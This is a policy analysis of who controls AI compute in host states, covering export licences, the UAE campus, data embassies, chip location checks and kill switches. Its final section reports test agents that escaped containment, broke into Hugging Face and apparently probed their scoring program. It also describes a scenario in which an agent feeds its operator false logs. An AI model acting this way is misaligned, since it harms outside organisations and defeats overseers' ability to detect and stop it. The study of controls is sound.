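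Helberg tried to reassure the region on 1 December, saying the State Department's message was that trustworthy entities would continue to get access to American technology. This is a statement of policy, and the same government decides who counts as trustworthy. A state planning to run its ministries on American chips for ten years needs several generations of hardware, and each may require a new licence from the administration then in office. The President's remarks changed no law, but they give such a state a good reason to buy spare parts early and to insist on delivery before full payment.

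### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The most ambitious American-supplied project is a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled in May 2025. At full size it would use about as much electricity as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, is building the campus through its data-centre company Khazna. The first large part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster built by G42 and operated by OpenAI and Oracle.

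The Commerce Department said that, as part of the deal, American companies would run the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services in the region. The UAE also promised to align its national security regulations more closely with those of the United States, prevent the diversion of American technology and invest in American data centres. The White House published summaries of these commitments, but the detailed terms are not public.

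Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country about 50,000 H100s over three years. Under the agreement, the UAE could receive ten times that number every year, and the chips would be newer and more powerful. The larger allowance is presumably due in part to the UAE's willingness to let American companies hold most of the chips.

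The United States has required licences for exports of advanced chips to the Gulf since 2023, and it kept that requirement when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its licences for the UAE covered computing power equal to 81,900 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips. The Biden administration had approved about a quarter of that, and the Trump administration approved the rest in September 2025. In November the Commerce Department also allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for themselves. Both companies had to accept security and reporting requirements.

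### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials had worried about G42's links to China, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The security obligations are set out in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract that Microsoft and G42 wrote in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

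The full text of Microsoft's agreement with G42 is unpublished. Microsoft says it covers physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, responsible use of AI, and checks on who the customers are. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that the company could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaches and enforce the agreement through arbitration in London. Microsoft therefore wouldn't depend on the UAE's courts. The arrangement also benefits the US government, because Microsoft must monitor G42 to keep its own licences.

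Smith also said that the companies had not yet settled how to protect model weights if Microsoft moved them to the UAE, where G42 staff would be close to the machines. The supplier fears that the host will use this physical access to copy the model, whereas hosts usually worry about outsiders getting into the service over the network.

### The four questions in Abu Dhabi

American companies operate much of the campus, but G42 has chips of its own, so the four control questions need separate answers for each part. Because the contracts are not public, the answers below are inferences from each party's role.

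| Question | Computing that American companies operate | Chips that G42 owns and operates |
|---|---|---|
| Who can disable it? | The operator, including on Washington's orders. The UAE can cut the power. | G42 and the UAE. Washington can stop later supplies. |
| Who can throttle it? | The operator, which allocates the capacity | G42. Washington can limit growth by licensing fewer chips. |
| Who can read it? | The operator, unless customers hold the keys and the data is encrypted in use | G42. American licence reports may reveal who the users are. |
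| Who approves rule changes? | The operator and the developer of the model | G42 for an open-weight model, and the developer for most closed ones |

The part of the UAE site that American companies run fails every question in the test for host control. The UAE could physically shut the site, but nothing published gives it the right to refuse a new model version or safety filter. An order like the one Anthropic received in June could affect an Emirati ministry, through an American operator, on the day it was issued.

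G42's own chips come much closer to host control. The UAE has developed its own open-weight models, including the Falcon series, and could run them on these chips without asking an American company. However, NVIDIA still signs the firmware, and the Commerce Department's reporting requirements continue after delivery. The department may also have required remote monitoring as a licence condition, which would create a remote connection to the chips, but outsiders can't check because the conditions are unpublished.

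The UAE's main protection is probably economic. It supplies land, energy and a lot of money, and American companies would lose a valuable site if Washington cut it off. This may be enough for the UAE because it is so rich and Washington wants to keep it away from Chinese technology. Brunei, or a poorer state with a $50 million grant, could not count on the same treatment.

### Which law wins in a conflict

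At least four kinds of rules apply to a data centre of this sort, and no court or treaty ranks them all.

| Source of the rule | Example | Who enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host law | Malaysian law on the sovereign cloud | The host's courts, regulators and police | It can't compel a foreign company to deliver new chips or updates |
| Contract | The agreement between Microsoft and G42 | Arbitrators, then courts that recognise their award | The winner usually gets money, not a working service |
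| US licence conditions | Customer checks and monthly chip reports | The Commerce and Justice Departments | American officials can't enter a foreign data centre without the host's consent |
| Agreement between states | The UAE's promise to prevent diversion | The two governments | Few such agreements let a court decide disputes |

Suppose the Commerce Department orders an American operator in Malaysia to stop serving a ministry, and a Malaysian court orders it to continue. The court can fine the local subsidiary, punish its managers and send officers to the site. The Commerce Department can act against the American parent, and wilful violations of export law carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The parent would probably obey the Commerce Department, because most of its staff, assets and customers are within reach of the US authorities.

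Malaysia could then seize the machines, but whether this helped would depend on how much technical control it already had. If the American company held the encryption keys, or if the servers needed the company's identity system to start, the government would own machines it couldn't use. If Malaysian staff already ran the service with their own keys, seizure would be unnecessary, and the American order would mainly affect repairs and future deliveries.

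A contract gives the host only limited protection against a cut-off. Suppliers usually insist on a clause that excuses them when export law forbids performance. Even without that clause, an arbitrator can award damages but can't issue an export licence. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitral awards under the New York Convention, so a contract is a good way for a host to recover its money. But the convention also lets a court refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy, so an American court might not enforce an award against a company for obeying an American security order.

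An agreement between governments could in principle bind the United States, but a fact sheet or joint statement of intentions normally creates no legal duty. A treaty does create one, and under international law a state can't use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. Congress can still override a treaty in US law by passing a later statute, and trade agreements commonly exempt measures that a government considers essential to its security. A host state would need a promise of supply that expressly limited that exemption, and no published American text contains such a promise.

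Host states can challenge the licence rules by questioning whether BIS had the power to make them. The Remote Access Security Act has not become law, and WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule. A lawsuit would be difficult because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review. A challenger would have to show that BIS went beyond its legal powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

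In practice, Malaysia has mostly chosen to avoid a conflict. When the United States blacklisted seven firms, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host the firms, lease them space or provide them with services (The Straits Times, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*). Asked about the chip rules, the second finance minister said "We will comply" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Malaysia had already agreed in October 2025 to cooperate with Washington on export controls and sanctions (Oman Observer, *Trump opens Asia trip with trade deals*, 2025).

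Malaysia has strong reasons to comply. It wants to keep smugglers out of a growing industry. In its worst case, the Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the new rules could lower the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further blacklisting. Control of the machines doesn't protect a host state from this kind of economic pressure, and once Malaysian agencies enforce an American blacklist, it takes effect inside the country's data centres without any American official entering them.

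### Data embassies

In all the cases above, the host state tries to prevent foreign law from applying to machines on its territory. With a data embassy, by contrast, the host invites another state, the guest, to keep computers in the country and agrees not to exercise its legal powers over them.

Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in 2017. Estonia keeps most of its public records only in digital form. It had suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, and it shares a border with Russia. It wanted copies of its most important databases, such as the population and land registers, stored abroad so that the state could keep functioning if it lost its data centres at home. Luxembourg provides space in a high-security data centre, and Estonia owns and controls the systems it keeps there.

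Diplomatic law protects embassies and their archives, but it wasn't clear that this protection covered a room of servers in a commercial or government data centre. Estonia and Luxembourg therefore wrote a separate treaty that borrows the main ideas from diplomatic law. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, and the equipment and data are immune from search and seizure. The room remains part of Luxembourg's territory, but Luxembourg has promised not to use the powers it would normally have there.

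Estonia is well protected from Luxembourg's courts and police, but it depends on Luxembourg for electricity, network connections and physical security, and it couldn't send its own officers if Luxembourg broke the agreement. Its main safeguards are Luxembourg's reputation as a place to store data and both countries' membership of the EU and NATO. The arrangement works mostly because Estonia chose its host carefully.

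Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar on a commercial scale. In April 2025 its communications regulator opened a public consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law with three types of hub:

- A private hub would serve a single foreign government, which would run its own systems there under its own law. This is closest to Estonia's data embassy.
- An extended hub would belong to a company operating under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the guest state, whose law would apply.
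- A virtual hub would let a Saudi provider host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state. Saudi authorities would help to carry out orders from that state's courts.

The private hub gives the guest government the most control. In a virtual hub, the guest state's law would apply, but a Saudi company would still run the machines, so the customer would be legally protected but have no technical control. The draft also lets Saudi Arabia act when it considers its security or sovereignty at risk. A guest state would want its bilateral agreement to narrow that exception before moving anything important there.

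A data embassy could help a state that has too little electricity or too few engineers for a national AI service, or one that fears invasion more than it fears its suppliers. The state would give up physical control of the site and rely on a legal promise instead. It would gain no protection against the United States, which is not a party to the arrangement. If Estonia put American AI chips in its data embassy in Luxembourg, Luxembourg's police would have to stay outside, but American rules on who may use the chips would still apply. American exporters need a licence to send the chips to Saudi Arabia, so a guest state there would also depend on Washington's approval.

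## Location checks and remote switches in AI chips

The United States enforces its rules on exported AI chips mostly through licences, paperwork and the threat of penalties. Some American legislators and researchers want to build part of this enforcement into the chips. Under one proposal, chips would report their location, which would help to catch smugglers. Under a more drastic one, chips would stop working without a permit from abroad, which would end host control no matter how well the host had secured the rest of its service. In 2025 China and NVIDIA disputed whether both kinds of function already existed.

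### The dispute over the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. Shortly after the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on selling it there, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned NVIDIA's executives on 31 July 2025. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the CAC asserted that tracking and remote shutdown technologies built into the H20 gave it a "backdoor" vulnerability, meaning a hidden way in.

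The CAC doesn't appear to have published any technical evidence. It said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that such technologies were mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit proof, and that some American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA thus had to show that a function did not exist, which is very hard when outsiders can't fully inspect the chip's firmware.

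NVIDIA replied at once that its products have no backdoors that allow remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). A few days later it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also argued against ever adding such functions. Neither side has publicly proved its case.

The Chinese government still discouraged companies from using the H20. By 12 August it had sent notices to a range of them, with the strongest warnings against government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the notices don't show that officials believed the allegation. But they do show that a host state can stop trusting a supplier on little evidence.

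NVIDIA later told Reuters that no feature in its GPUs lets the company or any remote actor disable them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. The denial is compatible with the licensing system that slows some virtual machines, because that system works through software on the customer's servers. The difference would matter little to a ministry whose service had slowed down. Even if the denial is true, it covers only the chips as they are now, not as they might be after a firmware update.

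### How a signal's delay shows where a chip is

A location check can use the time a message takes to travel instead of satellite navigation, which is easy to fake and works badly indoors. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signed number. The server measures how long the reply took and checks the signature to confirm which chip answered.

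Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them travelling in each direction, so the chip is no further away than

200 km per ms × 10 ms / 2 = 1,000 km.

The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight and every router on the way adds delay. A smuggler can slow a chip's reply to make it seem further away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem nearer. However, the bound assumes the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chain of radio relays could stretch the limit in this example to 1,500 km.

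Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre, and a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds can't be there. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds doesn't prove that the chip is in China, because the network may have been busy. The server would therefore repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not always which side of a land border it is on.

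The method is also cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of research on 20 proposed controls, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method's main weakness is probably the chip's key. If a smuggler could extract the key, a small computer near the landmark server could use it to answer in the chip's place while the chip ran in another country.

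NVIDIA already has a tool of this sort, called Fleet Intelligence. The software sends data from customers' GPUs to NVIDIA and uses communication delays to assess where the GPUs are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA says the program on customers' machines is read-only, and it has published the source code so customers can check.

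NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional when the company introduced it in 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. NVIDIA gave no start date and did not mention governments that run their own chips.

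A function that only reports a chip's location doesn't let anyone disable or throttle the service, or see its prompts and answers. But Fleet Intelligence also gathers data on the servers, the GPUs and the network between them in near real time. This data probably shows how heavily a customer uses its machines and when, which a defence ministry might well consider secret. A disconnected service can't send such data or respond to a landmark server, so a host that wanted both disconnection and American chips would have to prove the chips' location another way.

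### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling, would let the host do so. The original version, from May 2025, was simpler and faster. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification for every covered chip (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June the bill's Republican sponsor offered a version for the annual defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

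The June text gives the department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism", which must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern". Those destinations are countries under American arms embargoes and any others the Commerce Secretary adds. Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. It can take any of these forms:

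- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from an American company, or another body the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by signal delay, using software or firmware;
- other methods that the department decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill therefore requires checks against diversion, but not necessarily location checks by the chip, and it does not require a way to disable chips. Under its terms, nothing in the bill may be construed to direct the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip working outside an approved area. The bill also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

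The June text of the bill says the department has no duty under the Act to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid the department to require one or a company to build one. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, therefore overstates the text when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The text also leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged, so the department might still try to demand a switch as a condition of an export licence.

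An American company that vouches for the chips must certify that it keeps continuous control over them, including their operation, repair and disposal, so host control would be impossible if this were the only option. Audits are much more compatible with host control. Inspectors could visit the building, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a list, without any network connection or access to the service. The host would have to let foreign inspectors in, but it could watch them work.

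The department would decide which methods are acceptable, and it could set different rules for different regions and buyers. It could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to report any failure to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Two years after the bill became law, the department would have to consider stronger mechanisms, which it could then make compulsory. If a host accepts audits in 2027, the department might no longer consider them sufficient in 2031.

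Critics disagree about whether the bill asks too much or too little. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), NVIDIA's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, that the company could meet them. This is Foster's account, and NVIDIA put nothing in writing, but its announcement about Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes the account easier to believe. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill asks too little because audits need only be "periodic". A smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips for the day, so inspections should be random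 or at very short notice.

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act had not passed, but the Senate's version of the defence bill already contained it. On 3 December the last legislator whose agreement was needed approved including it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Her unnamed sources said the Act had changed very little in the negotiations. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though the final wording on kill switches will need checking.

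### Offline licensing: a switch without a connection

Offline licensing is a proposal for a chip that needs a fresh signed permit to keep working. It resembles a prepaid electricity meter. The chip holds an allowance of time or computation, and the allowance shrinks as the chip runs. Before it runs out, the operator has to load a new permit:

1. The chip generates a random number, and the operator sends it to the licensor along with the chip's identity.
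2. The licensor decides whether to renew. If it agrees, it signs a permit that names the chip, contains the random number and states the new allowance.
3. The operator loads the permit into the chip. A USB stick will do, so the data centre never needs a live connection.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits at the factory. If the signature is valid, the chip restores its allowance.

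Without a valid permit, the chip slows down or stops. Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU whose permit has expired falls to 1 per cent of its performance. James Petrie, who has published the most detailed design for an off-switch, would instead spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

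A service built on such chips would not meet the definition of host control, even if it were completely disconnected from outside networks, because the licensor can disable it by not renewing the chips' permits. Suppose a host has 1,000 chips with 90-day permits, and the supplier state forbids further renewals 10 days after the last renewal. The service runs normally for another 80 days. After that, under the RAND design, it has the computing power of about 10 chips.

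The host can't avoid this by collecting permits in advance, because each permit must contain a random number the chip has only just generated. If the allowance counts computations instead of days, the host could make it last twice as long by using the chips half as much, but it would still run out. The licensor could also demand usage logs, proof of location or the installation of a new safety filter in return for each renewal, and so gain influence over all four questions that define host control.

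Tests before purchase might not reveal that a chip depends on a renewable permit. A host should move a server's clock forward to find expiring certificates, but this test could miss a permit that counts computations or relies on a clock inside the chip. The host should therefore have the supplier state in the contract whether any function of the chip depends on renewing a permit.

Offline licensing could help the host if the host were the licensor. Chips stolen from a national data centre would stop working within weeks, because only the host could sign new permits. But the host's key would have to go into the chip at the factory, and the host would need a way to check that the maker hadn't added another key of its own.

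### Rules that change only with several signatures

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a more ambitious proposal. They add a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the rest of the machine, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It can monitor the instructions and data that pass through and enforce rules on them. A rule might limit how much computation a training run can use, or require that a model pass certain tests first. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

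The hardware is "flexible" because its owners can install new rules after they buy it, provided the right parties have signed them. Control of the chip therefore depends on whose signatures are required. *Part III* of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival states might use such hardware to enforce international agreements on AI.

Suppose the host and six other states each hold one key, and the guarantee processor accepts a new rule only if at least five of the seven have signed it. The host needs four other states to help it change a rule and two to help it block one, because three refusals leave only four possible signatures. Any five of the other six can also change the rules in the host's own data centre over its objection.

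The host would be better off with a veto, which would require its signature to be one of the five. That leaves 15 possible groups of five.

| Signatures required | Who can change a rule | Who can block a change | What the host can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's only | The host | The host | Change and block |
| Any five of seven | Any five members | Any three members | Neither |
| Five of seven, including the host | The host with any four others | The host, or any three others | Block |
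| All seven | All seven together | Any one member | Block |

With a veto, the host can stop outsiders from imposing a rule on it, including one the other six consider necessary for safety. But it can't relax a rule unless four of them agree, so it has only half of host control. Requiring signatures from both host and supplier for software updates has the same effect on a smaller scale. Some states might accept this limit as part of an agreement that also binds their rivals.

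A veto is also less useful if the rules expire. If the chips need a renewed permit every 90 days and five members must sign it, any three can shut down the host's service by refusing to sign, and the host can't veto their refusal. Aarne and Petrie consider giving updates limited lifetimes, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback. A host should insist on a baseline that lets its chips keep running at full speed when the members can't agree.

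The choice of members matters as much as the number. If the supplier state and four close allies hold five of the seven keys, the supplier state may in practice set the rules for everyone. A small state that buys the chips without holding a key has no say in those rules.

All of this depends on the hardware doing what its designers claim. Aarne and Petrie propose open designs that experts from many countries could examine, since a secret flaw in the guarantee processor could bypass all the signatures. They cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. If rival blocs can't agree on one design, each could build its own guarantee processor, and the machine would pass everything through both and lock down if their outputs differed. This would make it harder for either bloc to use a hidden flaw to loosen the rules, but either might be able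 to stop the machine by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

The factory needs watching as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart about one finished device in every 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance that the inspectors would pick at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

For a batch of 100, it would be only about 10 per cent. A small national service could run on a few hundred chips, so an attacker interested in one country might need to alter very few. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also assign finished devices to customers at random, so that an attacker couldn't be sure that an altered batch would reach its target.

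### Which mechanisms exist

Ansari rates each of the 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, based on published research up to early 2026. "Currently deployable" means production systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table gives the ratings most relevant to host control.

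| Mechanism | Can it stop a chip? | Verdict in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | No | Currently deployable |
| Register of chips and their owners | No | Near-term |
| Location check by signal delay, in software | No | Near-term |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | No | Requires R&D |
| Secure counter of a chip's computations | Only if it enforces a limit | Requires R&D |
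| FlexHEG | Yes, if its rules say so | Requires R&D |
| Off-switch that needs regular permits | Yes | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement, including by location | Yes | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | It can stop a run from starting | Speculative |

Functions that only report are thus much closer to use than those that can stop a chip. Software location checks are now further along than Ansari's rating suggests, because NVIDIA has since begun running them on a large scale through Fleet Intelligence. That doesn't show that a determined smuggler couldn't evade them.

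Many of the parts for a switch also exist. The H100 has secret keys built in at the factory, starts only with signed firmware, can produce attestations and counts its own computations. A maker could probably combine these into a weak licensing system quite quickly. Ansari considers the existing counters the least secure basis for such a system, because firmware can access them and they were designed for finding faults. A version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On that estimate, work that began now would produce widespread switches in 2032 at the earliest.

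NVIDIA chips that a host bought in 2026 are therefore unlikely to contain a hardware off-switch of this kind, but the host will have to check again each time it replaces them.

### If someone steals or abuses the switch

NVIDIA's main objection to built-in switches is that outsiders could seize them. David Reber, its chief security officer, called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025). The company points out that hospitals, air traffic systems and scientific laboratories use its chips. It also has a commercial interest in the argument, since foreign customers who suspect a switch may buy from someone else, but that doesn't reduce the danger.

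The harm a stolen signing key could do depends on the chips' design. If chips shut down when they receive a signed command, the thief can shut down every chip that accepts commands signed with that key. Other chips need regular permits to keep running, and a thief could use the key to issue permits for smuggled ones. That would defeat the system's purpose but wouldn't interrupt anyone's service. To cause a mass shutdown of these chips, an attacker would have to stop the licensor from issuing permits, for instance by destroying its keys or taking its signing system offline for longer than the permits last. An ordinary accident at the licensor could also cause one.

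The bigger worry for a host state is that the switch's rightful holder will abuse it. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political, because whoever had the authority to disable the chips would gain leverage that many states would find unacceptable. A supplier state that had promised to use the switch only against smugglers might later use it in a trade dispute, and the host would have no technical defence.

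The designers reply that no single party should control the switch. Under the five-of-seven arrangement, a thief would need five keys to impose a new rule, and no government could impose one alone. Open designs and shared oversight of factories would make secret functions harder to hide. Ansari adds that the hardware needn't be impossible to break into as long as tampering leaves traces inspectors can find, the same approach international inspectors use to guard nuclear material.

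The reply to theft is fairly convincing, because stealing five well-guarded keys from five governments is much harder than stealing one. It would be less convincing if the permits expired, because an attacker could then stop every chip by disabling only three of the seven keys. The reply to abuse is weaker, because requiring five keys protects a host from one hostile government but not from five that agree, and several governments often impose sanctions together. Ansari also notes that nobody has yet designed in detail a system in which several independent countries must agree before a chip shuts down.

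NVIDIA's firmware signing key is already dangerous in the wrong hands, as the designers could fairly point out. But a host can refuse a firmware update it doesn't trust, while a chip that needs regular permits would stop working if the host refused to install anything.

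## Stopping a dangerous AI system that only the host can reach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as by writing and running code. OpenAI could have ended the test at any time, but for more than a week it didn't know it needed to. In a host-controlled service, the host would be responsible for both noticing the problem and stopping it.

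### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking part in an internal test of how well an unreleased model could attack computer systems. OpenAI said the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* reports that OpenAI had its safeguards down during the test and that containment failed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files on it over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of them carried out the attack (all figures from Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*). METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be working out how the scoring program functioned. Early accounts had said they were looking for the answers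 to their test.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to its own report, OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* explains that someone had misconfigured supposedly isolated test environments and left them connected to the internet. The models had also been told they were in a simulation. Both companies probably know more about AI agents than almost anyone, yet they missed what their own agents were doing.

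Suppose a defence ministry had run the same test on a host-controlled service abroad. If the site had no internet connection, the agents probably couldn't have reached Hugging Face, because physical disconnection is a much better barrier than a software setting. But host control only requires that outsiders can't get into the system. A host might well allow outbound connections, since many useful agents need them to search the web or order supplies.

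In that case Hugging Face would have traced the attack to an address in a foreign country and asked someone there for help. OpenAI had the logs, the model and the authority to end the test all within one company, and it still took four days to react to the announcement. Like OpenAI, the ministry would have had to match the complaint to its own logs, perhaps with fewer specialists. It might also have been reluctant to admit it was testing cyberweapons. The model's supplier could have offered advice, but it couldn't have looked at the logs or stopped the test.

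### Who owns the switch at each layer

Refineries and chemical plants have standard emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a piece for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes what the equivalent for AI might look like. It identifies possible switches at many levels, from the chips and the building to the software and networks through which an AI system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", whoever has the technical control to carry out a shutdown order, and this may not be the company that developed the technology.

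Every level also offers narrow and broad measures. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Broad measures do more collateral damage, so the choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the supplier might only need to restrict that person's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several companies may have to take broad measures together.

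Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone needs to know before ordering a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Host control makes most of this easier for the host, which owns the switches for the building, the control plane and the model. A minister may need to make only one phone call. Stopping the system is harder for everyone else. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system might need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them. Persuading a foreign government that distrusts the caller could take longer still.

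### Why cutting the power is slow

American officials could not lawfully cut the power to a dangerous AI system fast enough, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026). The rules for the power grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away (Heatmap, *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue*, 2026). Officials could probably get a court order eventually, but the system might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

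Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six steps. The first three columns of the table below summarise their account, which covers only the United States. The last column is an inference about a host-controlled service abroad.

| Step | Who acts in the United States | Why it might fail | Under host control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Only the host can see the logs |
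| Cut network links and revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about | The host acts, but other websites can close accounts they issued |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control | The developer can't do this at all |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | The host can send in its own staff |
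| Force others to cut the network | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed route is enough | Other states can block traffic on their own networks |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or the agent uses computers abroad | The host can stop the generators too |

The white paper's main scenario closely resembles host control. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The developer has no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and starts extorting money, while feeding the firm false logs. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a catastrophic emergency.

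They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent's machines, several legal and institutional uncertainties, and backup power at the site. The machines are hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

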